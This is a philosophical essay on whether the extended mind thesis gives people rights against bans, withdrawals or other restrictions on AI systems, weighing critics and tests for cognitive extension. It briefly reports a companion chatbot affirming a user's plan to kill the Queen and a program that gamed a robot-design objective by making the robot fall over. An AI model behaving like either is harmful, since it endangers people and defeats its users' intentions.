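# Does the extended mind thesis ground individual rights against restrictions on AI use?

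## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, not only aids to it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, with a notebook as their main example. Most of the debate since then has been about whether the thesis is true. Less has been written about what would follow morally if it were, but artificial intelligence has made that question more urgent. People now keep their notes, plan their days and work through problems with systems that a company can switch off and a government can prohibit. If such a system can be part of someone's mind, restricting it may be closer to interfering with the person than to regulating a product. Some writers conclude that individuals have a right against such restrictions, or at least that whoever imposes one owes them an unusually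 strong justification.

The recent withdrawal of an AI service shows what users can lose. Limitless sold a pendant that recorded its wearer's conversations and supplied transcripts and searchable summaries through an app. The business news site Verdict places it among AI assistants meant for memory support. Meta then bought the company, and on 5 December 2025 the service stopped in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and several other countries. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, co-founder Siroker gave users there until 19 December to download their records before the company permanently deleted their accounts.

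A woman in Leeds with a failing memory might have worn the pendant every day and usually checked the app when she needed to know what she had promised, and to whom. If she acted in time, she still has her transcripts, but she can no longer search them in the way she had come to depend on. The ordinary view is that the company has taken away a service, which she might replace or claim a refund for, but it could also be said to have taken part of her memory. Limitless had described its aims in somewhat similar terms. The technology news site TechInformed quotes its stated mission as "freeing the human mind from its biological limitations."

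Vold and Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, imagine Helen, who is 80 and has Alzheimer's disease. Her glasses label the objects in front of her, warn her of hazards, recognise her family's faces and guide her when she goes out. Clinical technology could not do this when they wrote, but it has since come close. In 2026 an AI assistant for smart glasses called CrossSense won a £1 million prize for dementia technology. According to Nesta's *AI smart glasses companion announced as winner*, it learns each wearer's routines, adapts as the dementia progresses and should reach the public in early 2027. In *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, Elton (2026) describes watching Carole Greig, who is 71, lives alone and has early-stage dementia, make tea while a voice from the glasses told her where to find the milk. Greig had tried the glasses at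 only half a dozen sessions and still copes well without them, whereas Helen would lose abilities she uses every hour if someone switched hers off.

### Otto, Inga and the notebook

The argument that Helen would lose part of her mind goes back to *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998). The paper begins with the video game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to put it where they have already decided it should go.

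Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that performs the same rotation. Most people would count what the implant does as part of the player's thinking. But the implant and the button perform the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. Treating that difference as decisive assumes what is in dispute. From this they draw what later writers call the parity principle, that a process outside the head counts as mental if it would count as mental inside the head. They add that removing the outside component lowers the person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would.

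The example of Otto and Inga responds to sceptics who accept all of this about processing but hold that beliefs, desires and other truly mental states are in the brain. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed this about the museum before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them until they need them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He also hears about the exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

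Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for Inga. It is possible to say instead that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, but this would add a clause about the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything he does, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour by citing her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin whose body is identical to Otto's but who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and on their account he has a different belief from Otto.

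Not everything a person consults qualifies as part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get at the information. He automatically believes what he reads there. He consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They regard the requirement of past endorsement as arguable, since a person might acquire a belief without consciously accepting it. The other three features have become known as the trust and glue conditions, which require a resource to be reliably available, easily consulted and automatically believed.

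These conditions allow for interruptions. Otto does not have his notebook in the shower, but Inga sleeps and sometimes drinks too much, and nobody says that she loses her beliefs at those times. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, so on this view the possibility of loss does not stop a thing from being part of a mind. The conditions also do not draw a sharp line. A diary that its owner often forgets to check counts less clearly than Otto's notebook, and some cases may have no definite answer. Other people can qualify too, such as the partner in a very interdependent couple. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet of 1998 would probably fail the conditions for anyone not "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting." Many more people fit that description now. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies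 the general idea to chatbots and similar systems, and describes building thinking systems that mix biological and other resources as part of human nature.

Clark and Chalmers address the moral question in one sentence near the end of their 1998 paper. After suggesting that Otto himself, not only his mind, extends beyond his skin, they write that it may be that interfering with someone's surroundings will in some cases have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person." They offer no argument for this and do not say which cases they mean. Later authors have often quoted the sentence, sometimes without the "may be".

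### Part of the mind, or support for it

The main rival to the extended mind thesis is embedded cognition, the claim that outside things influence and support thinking that itself happens inside the body. Its defenders can agree that Otto would be lost without his notebook, that his brain has adapted to having it, and that a psychologist who ignored it would misunderstand him. They deny only that the notebook is part of his mind. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe the difference as one between constituting and causing. On the extended view, the notebook is part of the machinery of Otto's thinking, as his neurons are, while on the embedded view it affects that machinery from outside, as a good night's sleep or a quiet room might.

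*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why this could matter morally. Otto mentions that he wants to visit the museum, and someone tears the page with the address out of his notebook. If the extended mind thesis is true, this person has physically altered the basis of one of Otto's beliefs, just as someone would alter the basis of Inga's by chemically changing the circuits that hold her memory. Suppose a friend then calls and takes Otto to the museum, so that he never notices the missing page. On the embedded view, little is wrong beyond the damaged notebook and the malicious intention. On the extended view, someone has still removed a belief from Otto's mind without his consent. Those who place the mind in the brain must look for an interference with it in the loss's later effects on the person, whereas Tesink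 and colleagues point out that, if the extended mind thesis is true, removing part of the mind is already an interference.

If an AI system is part of its user's mind, the user also takes on liabilities. Clowes and colleagues describe a recruiter who relies on an AI system to assess candidates, but the system turns out to discriminate. If the system is a tool that misled the recruiter, suspicion falls first on its developer. If it is part of the recruiter's mind, the biased decisions look like the recruiter's own.

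Vold and Hernández-Orallo define an "AI extender" as an AI system coupled so closely to a person's thinking that removing it removes an ability the person had. Their definition requires that all of the benefit, or more than all of it, disappear with the system. More than all of it disappears if the user ends up worse off than before using the system, perhaps because an unaided skill has faded in the meantime. They hold that an AI extender is literally part of its user's mind. Someone who prefers embedded cognition can accept that Helen would lose the ability but deny that the system was part of her mind.

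### Kinds of right

Writers in this area use "right" in several senses. A moral right is a claim that a person has on others whether or not any law recognises it. A legal right exists because a constitution, statute, treaty or court has established it. The right most often at issue is the right to mental integrity, which is the right not to have one's mind interfered with without consent. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a legal right to respect for their mental integrity, though Tesink and colleagues note that the legal texts do not explain what mental integrity consists of. Several philosophers defend a moral right of the same name. Tesink and colleagues ask only what this moral right would cover if the extended mind thesis were true, and do not argue that it is true.

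Rights also differ in what they require of other people. A claim against interference requires others not to take something away or block it, but it does not oblige anyone to supply it. A claim to provision requires someone to supply it or keep supplying it. If Otto has only a claim against interference, nobody may confiscate his notebook, but no shop has to give him a new one when the pages run out. If he has a claim to provision, somebody must make sure he gets one, and we would still need to determine who. Most defenders of the right to mental integrity describe it as a claim against interference. Tesink and colleagues leave open the possibility that it does more than forbid interference, and also entitles people to some kinds of control over their own minds.

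Finally, rights differ in strength. An absolute right is one that no reason can outweigh; many people think the right not to be tortured is absolute. A pro tanto right always counts but can be outweighed by strong enough reasons. Freedom of movement is an example, since a government may confine people during an epidemic if the danger is great enough and no milder measure would contain it. The people confined still have their right during the quarantine, which is why the government must show that the danger is real and end the confinement when the danger has passed.

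### The argument in six steps

The case for a right against restrictions on AI use runs as follows.

1. Things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind.
2. Some AI systems are such parts for some of their users.
3. Parts of a mind share the protection that minds have, wherever those parts are.
4. Restricting a person's use of such a system interferes with that part of the person's mind.
5. So the restriction needs the justification that interference with a mind needs.
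6. The protection also covers getting such a system, and not only keeping one.

Clark and Chalmers supply the first step, which critics of the extended mind reject. The claim about AI systems in step 2 is narrow because, for Vold and Hernández-Orallo, whether a tool is part of someone's mind depends on whether she needs it to complete the task, whether she trusts the information it gives her, and how far it has become fitted to her. So the same pair of glasses could be part of Helen's mind but not her neighbour's, and inspecting the glasses alone would not show whether they were part of anyone's mind.

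Step 3 introduces the moral claim. Clark and Chalmers only suggested it, but the philosopher Neil Levy later turned it into a principle, ethical parity, which holds that altering an outside prop for thinking is, other things equal, morally like altering the brain. Step 4 concerns what counts as interference. A rule that forbids Helen to wear her glasses leaves the glasses and their software unchanged, so the argument works only if separating her from them also interferes with her mind. Clowes and colleagues report that Vold and Hernández-Orallo are concerned with much more than bans, and want manufacturers to obtain informed consent before updating an AI extender, discontinuing it or looking at its data.

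The conclusion in step 5 is about the burden of justification. If an AI system is part of someone's mind, the ordinary reasons for regulating or discontinuing a product, such as cost, convenience or a modest gain in safety, might not be enough. Some restrictions could still be justified, just as the right to mental integrity does not rule out every compulsory psychiatric treatment.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, make nearly this whole argument about people who hold long, personal conversations with AI systems. They reason that when a system works as part of a user's thinking, a restriction on it targets the person rather than the tool, so the institution that imposes it must meet a much higher standard of justification. They ask institutions to state what they are doing, to whose thinking, on what grounds, and with what chance for the user to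 consent or object, but they do not ask for an end to such restrictions. That demand fits a pro tanto right, since no justification could override an absolute one. Bye and Kuhlmann also try to avoid depending on the extended mind thesis. They say that even if the system only supports thinking from outside, disrupting it requires a justification in proportion to what the user loses. They also appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to decide about one's own mental processes, which other writers defend without any claim about where the mind ends.

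Step 6, the right to acquire an AI system, does not follow from steps 1 to 5. Those steps concern a person who already has an AI system as part of her mind and stands to lose it, whereas someone who has never used the system has no such part for anyone to interfere with. A defender of step 6 therefore needs a further premise, for instance that people are entitled to extend their minds as well as to keep them whole. Step 6 can be read as a claim against interference, so that nobody may stop Helen from buying the glasses if someone is willing to sell them, or as a stronger claim to provision, so that somebody must see that she has them.

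### The restrictions at issue

People who object to "restrictions on AI" may have any of five main kinds of measure in mind, and the six steps do not apply to all of them in the same way.

- Bans on possession or use. A government might prohibit a type of system outright, or an institution might forbid it in one place. Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen's grandson Lewis, who is ten, has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and uses an AI device that helps him concentrate. His school lets him take it into exams. A school with a stricter policy would be banning its use for a few hours at a time.

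- Limits on who may use a model. The system stays available, but only to adults, say, or to licensed professionals, or to organisations that the developer has vetted. An age limit could cut Lewis off from a device that his grandmother may go on using.

- Withdrawal by a provider. Limitless is one case. OpenAI's retirement of its model GPT-4o in 2026 is a much larger one, which by the estimate that Bye and Kuhlmann cite affected 800,000 users. Moody (2026), in *Mem is shutting down*, gave users of Mem, a note-taking app with an AI agent that learns from what they save, about two months' notice that it would close on 15 January 2027. A provider may withdraw a system for purely commercial reasons, with no wish to restrict anybody. It may also be responding to a law: after China prohibited AI services from engineering emotional dependence in 2026, major platforms removed their companion functions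 altogether, according to Bye and Kuhlmann. Withdrawal is also the case in which interference and provision are hardest to tell apart. Otto's notebook goes on working if everyone leaves him alone, whereas a system that runs on a company's servers works only while the company keeps running it.

- Limits on releasing weights. The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them, and a powerful enough computer, can run the model without its developer's help or permission. A rule against publishing weights takes nothing away from a person who uses the model through the developer's service. It does keep her from holding the model as Otto holds his notebook, in a form that no provider can switch off.

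- Limits on training. A government might forbid developers to train models above a certain size, or require them to show that a planned model is safe before they begin. The model does not yet exist, and nobody has come to think with it.

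## Whether an AI system can be part of a person's mind

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument require that a person's thinking sometimes takes place partly in a system she uses. Critics have attacked the general claim since 2001, when the usual example was a notebook. Most of their objections also apply to AI, though some are weaker and others stronger when the outside object can recognise faces or finish sentences.

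### Influencing a process and being part of it

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that defenders of the extended mind thesis confuse coupling with constitution. Defenders observe that a person and an object affect each other closely and reliably, and conclude that the object is part of the person's thinking. But one thing can affect a process without being part of it. An air conditioner's coil, compressor, valve and ducts all influence how its coolant evaporates, but the evaporation happens only in the coolant. Likewise, even if Otto's notebook influenced his remembering daily throughout his life, the remembering might still happen only in his head.

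Clark replies that Otto and the notebook together make up a system that remembers, and that the notebook belongs to this system because of its function there. He never meant that coupling makes the notebook itself think, and he notes that a single neuron does not think either. This answers the joke that a pencil must know arithmetic because a mathematician is holding it. The harder part of the objection remains, because we still need an account of which close connections make two things into one system.

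Adams and Aizawa also argue that a notebook lacks two features of human cognition. On their account, a thought has meaning in its own right, whereas ink on paper means something only because people have agreed how to read it. Human memory also has characteristic mechanisms, which psychologists can study as a kind, and a notebook has none of them. Clark replies with the position that *Embodying Bounded Rationality* describes as extended functionalism. On this view, a resource is cognitive because of its function in the system, wherever it is, so a notebook and the neurons of the hippocampus are equivalent to the extent that both support memory. Clark has also pointed out that people can picture a Venn diagram in their heads. The overlapping circles mean something only by convention, yet picturing them is plainly mental, so conventional meaning cannot by itself disqualify something from being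 part of a mental process.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, suggest a way to avoid the dispute. Other researchers already describe bodily processes that extend beyond an animal's body, such as the swimming of bluefin tuna and the digestion of certain insects, without needing to decide whether these are mental. Readers who dislike calling an outside process cognitive could call it computational instead. That is enough for Smart and colleagues' question of whether a database can extend a language model, but it doesn't help Helen. A right to mental integrity protects minds, so if her glasses only perform computations that her thinking depends on, step 1 fails.

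AI systems fare better than notebooks against this objection. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) stress in *AI Extenders* that these systems carry out some kinds of cognitive processing themselves, which notebooks do not. Adams and Aizawa could still deny that anything inside a model has meaning in its own right, but what happens in the model is closer to what happens in the head than anything a notebook does. However, a system that does its own recognising and planning also begins to look more like a second thinker and less like part of the person's mind.

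### Whether embedded cognition explains as much

Robert Rupert (2004, 2009) treats the extended mind thesis and embedded cognition as rival theories and considers which of them scientists have reason to adopt, so his criticism does not depend on finding a fallacy. He argues that embedded cognition accommodates the same facts about Otto without revising what psychologists mean by a mind. He adds that human memory has quirks that external records lack. People who have learned one list of word pairs take longer to learn a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, because the old pairs interfere. Otto can write down the second list as easily as the first. A science that classed his notebook and Inga's brain together could make very few generalizations that cover both.

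Rupert also considers what psychologists study over time. A child learning to read uses dozens of books, pencils and screens. Researchers want to follow the one child who persists through all of them. A series of short-lived systems, each made up of the child and a pencil, would be a poor substitute.

Later defenders of the extended mind accept that its inner and outer parts differ but deny that this matters. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* cites Robert Wilson and Clark for the view that these parts can be very unlike each other and still deeply integrated. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives the example of actors at the Globe theatre, who had to remember an enormous number of parts and did so with the help of props, plot diagrams and their positions on the stage. These aids helped because they worked differently from the actors' own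 memories.

Vold and Hernández-Orallo expect that AI extenders will need this kind of defence. The parity principle suits a device that makes up for a deficit, but it is awkward to apply to one that enhances a person's abilities. To show that an AI system with superhuman abilities would count as mental if it were in the head, one has to imagine somebody, perhaps a Martian, whose head contains such abilities.

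Giving up the demand for similarity answers Rupert's point about word lists, but not the rest of his case. A defender of embedded cognition can still fully describe the Globe in his own terms. His description is also simpler for a tool that someone uses for a week, but its advantage is less clear for a tool that never leaves its user. A psychologist who studied Helen without her glasses would be studying her in a condition she is rarely in. Rupert's argument therefore counts against extension in most cases of AI use, but it is weakest for the few long and close attachments on which the argument for rights mainly relies.

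Kim Sterelny accepts nearly all the facts that Clark and Chalmers appeal to, but regards Otto as an extreme example of a much more common practice. People have always supported their thinking with things around them, such as maps, tallies, teachers and labelled shelves, which Sterelny calls scaffolding. Most scaffolding is public, so other people can alter it, and some of them have reasons to mislead. A sensible person therefore treats outside information with a caution that she does not apply to her own memory. This risk is greater with AI than it was with maps, because a chatbot's provider has commercial interests and can change the chatbot overnight for every user.

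Sterelny, John Sutton, Richard Heersmink and Osler all treat the integration of such supports into a person's thinking as a matter of degree. On Heersmink's account, the degree depends on how much information passes between the person and the object and how intensively, how easily she can reach the object, how long the arrangement lasts, how far she trusts the object, how readily she can use and interpret it, how far it is fitted to her and how much it has changed her thinking. Otto's notebook scores high on nearly all of these, and a metro map that a visitor uses for a few days scores low. This account is plausible, but it means that the question "is this system part of her mind?" may have no yes-or-no answer. Anyone who wants a right to depend on the answer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

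The same lack of a boundary raises the worry known as cognitive bloat. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, his mind might also include every library he visits and everything he reads on the internet. The trust and glue conditions were meant to prevent this, but they worked partly because looking things up was inconvenient. Someone who looks up every doubtful fact on a phone and believes the first answer now meets those conditions for a large part of the internet.

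Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to also require that the person endorsed the information in the past. This requirement would exclude the internet, but it would also exclude generative AI almost entirely. A chatbot composes its answer when the user asks, so she could not have endorsed it earlier.

### The feedback test

Palermos (2013) argues in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* that three of these problems arise because nobody has supplied a principled criterion of constitution. They are the charge of confusing coupling with constitution, the worry about bloat, and the uncertainty about how extended cognition differs from embedded cognition. Palermos draws on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time, and proposes continuous two-way interaction as the criterion.

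Two equations can express the idea, where x is the state of a person's brain and y is the state of a device. If the device merely supplies information, its changes depend only on its own state, so dy/dt = g(y), while the person's depend on both, so dx/dt = f(x, y). An investigator can first work out what the device will do and then treat the result as an input to the person. If the person also affects the device from moment to moment, the device's equation becomes dy/dt = g(x, y), and the investigator has to solve the two equations together. The investigator can no longer separate the device's behaviour from the person's, and so has a reason to treat the pair as a single system.

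Other philosophers had already proposed that a system is extended if its inner and outer parts are related non-linearly, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes. Palermos's requirement is stricter, since a single one-way influence can also have a non-linear effect.

This test deals well with bloat. It rules out library books and ordinary web pages, which do not change as someone reads them. It allows a sheet of paper on which someone is doing long multiplication, because each figure she writes affects what she does next. Otto's notebook, the most famous example of an extended mind, is a doubtful case under this stricter test. The museum's address does not change while he reads it, and the only feedback is slow, since he writes things down one month and acts on them the next.

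Adams and Aizawa could object that continuous feedback is still only causation, not constitution. *Diachronic Constitution* gives the most direct reply. It argues that in a complex system whose parts keep affecting one another, reciprocal causation over time can amount to constitution. Even if this is right, feedback is not enough for the argument about rights. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other at every step, and neither becomes part of the other's mind. Feedback may show that two things form one system, but a right to mental integrity also requires the system, or the relevant part of it, to belong to someone's mind.

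Smart and colleagues encountered this question of ownership when they built a chatbot called Digital Andy, which combined a GPT model with a database of 58 publications by Clark, nearly a million words in all. When a user typed a question, an app searched the database, added the passages it found to the question and sent everything to the model. The database seemed to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto. Smart, the lead author, concludes that the database did not extend the model, because the model neither started nor controlled the search, though not all his co-authors agree about how much this matters. One could just as well describe the model as an extension of the app. In the usual human examples, a person starts the process, which then affects her in turn.

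### AI extenders and autonomous systems

Hernández-Orallo and Vold included a similar consideration in their 2019 account of AI extenders, which places uses of AI on a scale. At one end, a person A hands a task over completely to a system E, which replaces her for that task (A ← E). At the other, she learns the system's method and can do without it. Extension (A[E]) lies between these. She works through the system and needs it for as long as she wants the ability, but she still performs the task herself. Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish this from A + E, where the person and the system work together as two agents.

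Hernández-Orallo and Vold's main example is translation. Someone who submits a whole novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the work. Another person, who knows a little of both languages and uses a translation system regularly, gives it the easy passages, keeps those she expects it to get wrong and corrects sentences that make no sense. The result is better than she or the system could achieve alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold count her as extended, though the software could be the same in both cases. They call the system's lack of autonomy "crucial", because if the system were more autonomous, the arrangement would be a collaboration.

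Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, criticise this exclusion and the assumption that extension always improves the user's thinking. They instead propose a framework with several dimensions that allows for autonomous systems and distinguishes between AI that constitutes what the user does, AI that complements it and AI that substitutes for it.

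They are surely right that something can be part of a person's mind without improving it. A failing memory is still part of a mind, and an external part could also make a person think worse. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks telling his chatbot companion about the plan, and it had assured him that he was well trained and that the plan was viable. On Osler's account, his delusions were spread across him and the chatbot, so the chatbot could be part of his thinking without being good for him.

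The criticism about autonomy is harder to assess. Much of what the brain does is outside a person's control. People put a problem aside, sleep, and wake with an answer that still counts as their own. By the parity principle, independence alone should not disqualify an outside process either. But the sleeping brain can draw on everything the person knows and wants, whereas a system that works overnight from a page of instructions has little else to draw on. The objection to such a system is mainly that it has no exchange with its user while it works. A system that is partly independent but keeps responding to its user could still qualify, so Hernández-Orallo and Vold's exclusion seems too broad as a rule, though right about the cases that matter most for powerful AI.

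Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, adds a maintainability condition to the trust and glue conditions. The person must be able to keep judging whether the system deserves its place in her thinking, and to stop using it if it does not. Clark and Chalmers did not need to state this condition for a notebook, because a notebook does not interpret what its owner wants. Oliveira mentions an experiment in which David Ha let a program redesign the body of a simulated two-legged robot that had to travel between two points. The program made the robot so tall that it could reach its destination by falling over. A user whose assistant follows her instructions this literally may find out only afterwards, and by then she has lost the control that made it plausible to call the assistant part of her mind.

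### Answers that need checking

Clark is optimistic about generative AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he says that remembering how naturally humans build hybrid thinking systems should change how people think about the technology's threats and promises. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information seeking with AI, Clark holds that AI systems can in principle function as parts of an extended mind. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of critical use that keep the thinking people hand over from degrading the thinking they still do. His claim that AI systems can be part of a person's mind does not establish how many of today's users already use them that way.

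Hernández-Orallo's *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, from the same year, considers a more distant future in which AI has acquired every human skill. He argues that education would still have a purpose. People would mostly work in hybrids of humans and AI, so schools should teach, and examiners should assess, whatever a person contributes to the teams she is likely to join. He adopts the extended mind thesis as a way to think about this future, and does not offer the imagined future as evidence for it. His talk of teams also fits uneasily with the 2019 account, because a team is A + E, and an AI with every human skill would be an obvious candidate for a member in its own right.

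The strongest challenge to step 2 comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that a well-used language model is, strictly, "consulted, not extended". One of the trust and glue conditions is that a person automatically believes what the resource provides. Otto meets this condition because he does not check his notebook against other sources, but a careful user should check what a language model produces. The paper cites a 2024 study in which models reported 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right, and it describes automatic acceptance as the main way teams of humans and AI go wrong.

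Some of the evidence for this concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and if models become more reliable, it could be reasonable to believe their output automatically for more tasks. People also sometimes check their own memories. Someone may walk back to see whether she locked the door, even though her memory of locking it is part of her mind. An AI system could therefore be part of a person's mind even if she occasionally checks its output, but routinely checking anything important is much closer to how people treat an adviser.

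The trust and glue conditions concern what a person actually believes without checking, whether or not she should, so a credulous user meets a condition that a careful user fails. If rights followed from the classic conditions alone, people who accept every answer a chatbot gives would have the strongest claim to keep it, and Chail might have had a better claim than a doctor who verifies every answer. A defender of step 2 can avoid this result only by adding a standard of good use or relying on a different test.

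Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders" because, they say, this account does not require automatic belief. The translator in the 2019 example does correct the system as she works. But in their later chapter, Vold and Hernández-Orallo still count trust among the relevant features, by which they mean that the user rarely questions the tool's output. So the account weakens the requirement of automatic belief but does not remove it.

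The people who interact most with an AI system may also be the ones who check it most. Imperial College London's *The Humanity Stat* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues (2025) that followed 244 management consultants through about 5,000 interactions with AI. Sixty per cent worked in a continuous back-and-forth with the system, probing and extending its output and validating the results. Such users do well on Palermos's test but badly on the criterion of automatic belief. The reverse is true of someone who pastes the first answer into a report.

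Clark and Chalmers used Otto to argue about beliefs and the Tetris player to argue about processing, which makes the conflict less puzzling. If the claim is that a stored entry is one of Otto's beliefs, it matters whether he believes it automatically. The turning shape can be part of how a Tetris player solves the problem even if she doesn't believe anything she sees on the screen. An AI system that holds someone's memories therefore needs above all to satisfy the trust and glue conditions, while one that takes part in her reasoning needs the feedback.

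### Four cases

The table applies both tests to four ways of using AI. The verdicts assume that the general thesis is correct. If Rupert is right, all four systems are outside the mind.

| Case | Available, easily consulted, automatically believed | Continuous two-way feedback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory assistant for a person with dementia | Yes, if she wears it all day and acts on its prompts; no, during a short trial | Strong while it guides her through a task; weak when it only supplies a name | The best candidate of the four |
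| A general chatbot used daily for drafting | Available and easy to consult, but a careful user does not automatically believe it | Good when she revises with it line by line; absent when she orders a finished text | Borderline, and different from one user to the next |
| A model run on one's own machine with years of personal notes | The notes do as well as Otto's; new text from the model still needs checking | Slow but real, since notes shape answers and answers shape later notes | Strong for the notes, weaker for the model |
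| An agent that works for hours unsupervised | Hard to consult while it works; she may believe its report, as she might believe a colleague's | Little or none between the instruction and the result | Outside her mind on both tests |

The dementia case is strong partly because the device fills a gap. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* distinguishes such "palliative" extensions from "prosthetic" ones, which replace an ability the person still had. When a pair of glasses guides Helen through making tea, each movement she makes changes the next prompt, which in turn changes her next movement. But Oliveira's condition requires her to judge whether the glasses still deserve her trust, and dementia makes that harder. The people with the best claim that a system is part of their mind may therefore be among those who most need someone else to supervise it.

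Whether a chatbot can be part of a user's mind depends largely on what the user hands over to it. *Doom Researching* distinguishes three ways a researcher might use AI. She might have it find a reference or convert a unit, have it summarise the literature so that she doesn't have to read it, or let it decide which questions matter and what to conclude. In the first case she uses AI as a tool and still makes the judgements herself. In the last, she does no thinking of her own about the matter, so there is no thinking for the AI to be part of.

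Drafting falls somewhere in between, but unlike in Otto's case or the Tetris player's, a suggestion can arrive while the writer is still working out what she means to say, and help form the intention she will later regard as hers. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a category for this separate from ordinary extension. The proposal has some merit, because a sentence the writer adopts from the system does not record anything she had already thought, yet she did not simply receive it from someone else.

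Whether a person could have written a text without AI does not affect whether the AI system is part of her mind. Smart and colleagues imagine Inga, who has a good memory, using a notebook anyway, and see no reason to deny that it then plays the same role for her as it does for Otto. Similarly, people who can multiply in their heads still use paper. The test is whether the outside resource shapes what the person does when she uses it, so a suggestion she never reads is not part of her mind.

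A model on the user's own machine is more reliably available, since no company can withdraw it. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, describes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people host themselves and that keeps a lasting memory on their device. Zhao also proposes conditions for telling when such a system has become part of someone's thinking. The system must adapt to that person beyond what it does for users in general, and the person must adapt to it. Each one's adjustments must also depend on the other's for a sustained period, which Zhao suggests should be at least six months. These conditions exclude spell-checkers, because people adapt to them but the software doesn't learn how those people think.

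Zhao expresses the connection as mutual information, I(H; A) > τ, where H is the state of the person's thinking, A is the state of the AI system, and τ is a threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A detailed diary could score well on this measure because its contents track its owner's life, so a high value cannot distinguish a part of the mind from a good record of it. Zhao also requires that the system perform the mental function as the person would, including in new situations, and that it play a causal role in her thinking. By Zhao's account, two studies come closest to measuring everything the test of mutual adaptation requires, but neither does so fully. One studied programmers who had reorganised their work around a coding assistant, and the other studied people whose stated opinions moved towards a chatbot's.

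Zhao's proposal requires that taking the system away harm the person's performance more than switching to an equivalent tool would, and this condition matters a good deal for AI policy. Suppose someone with ten years of notes replaces the model that searches them, and after a week works as well as before. There was a strong case that the notes were part of her mind, but the old model was closer to a replaceable tool for searching them. Someone whose habits depend on the peculiarities of one model would have a better claim to that model, but she would have to show that the dependence is real, lasting, and more than familiarity.

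Some organisations compile an employee's messages, procedures and past decisions into an agent that answers colleagues and approves requests on the employee's behalf without supervision. Zhao thinks this process can meet all three conditions, although current versions mostly capture a snapshot. But an agent that makes the decisions a worker would have made may simply be a good replacement for her. If it went on approving requests after she had left the company, it would not be part of her mind.

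### What follows for powerful models

Greater capability supports the case for extension in one respect, because a better system makes fewer mistakes and so gives its user more reason to believe it without checking. But people also give better systems longer jobs. Margondai and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and measures the length of a task by the time a human would need. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. As the jobs get longer, the system does a larger share of the work without the user's involvement, which strengthens the case for calling it an assistant, a contractor or a colleague.

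At some point, a person may become part of an AI system's processing, rather than the system being part of the person's mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that in extended cognition the human organism remains "the core and currently the most active element". The word "currently" implies that the organism's leading role depends on the technology of the time. The paper then considers machine systems that draw people into their own processing. An agent that runs all day and contacts its user when it needs a password or an approval fits that description fairly well.

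Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) resist this line of thought in *AI as Part of Self*. They want developers to model AI as part of the user's self, and to seek safety in how person and system regulate each other rather than in external constraints on the system. Their reason is that AI now shapes what people notice and how they frame a choice before they begin to deliberate. This influence is a serious concern, but Adams and Aizawa's objection applies directly, because advertising also shapes attention without being part of anyone's mind. Gutoreva and colleagues also reserve goals and value judgements for the human partner, a division that becomes harder to maintain as the system acts more on its own. Their proposal is therefore more convincing as an account of how people might keep powerful AI within their own thinking than as evidence that they have done so.

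If the most independent systems are the least likely to be part of anyone's mind, step 2 gives little support to objections against limiting how long an agent may run unsupervised or what it may do without approval. Requiring approvals would, if anything, make the agent slightly more likely to count as part of its user's mind. A ban on a powerful model is harder to assess, because someone may use the same model both to run agents overnight and to work line by line. That person might be able to claim that the ban affects part of their mind if no other model could replace it, but nobody can make this claim about a model on the day it is released.

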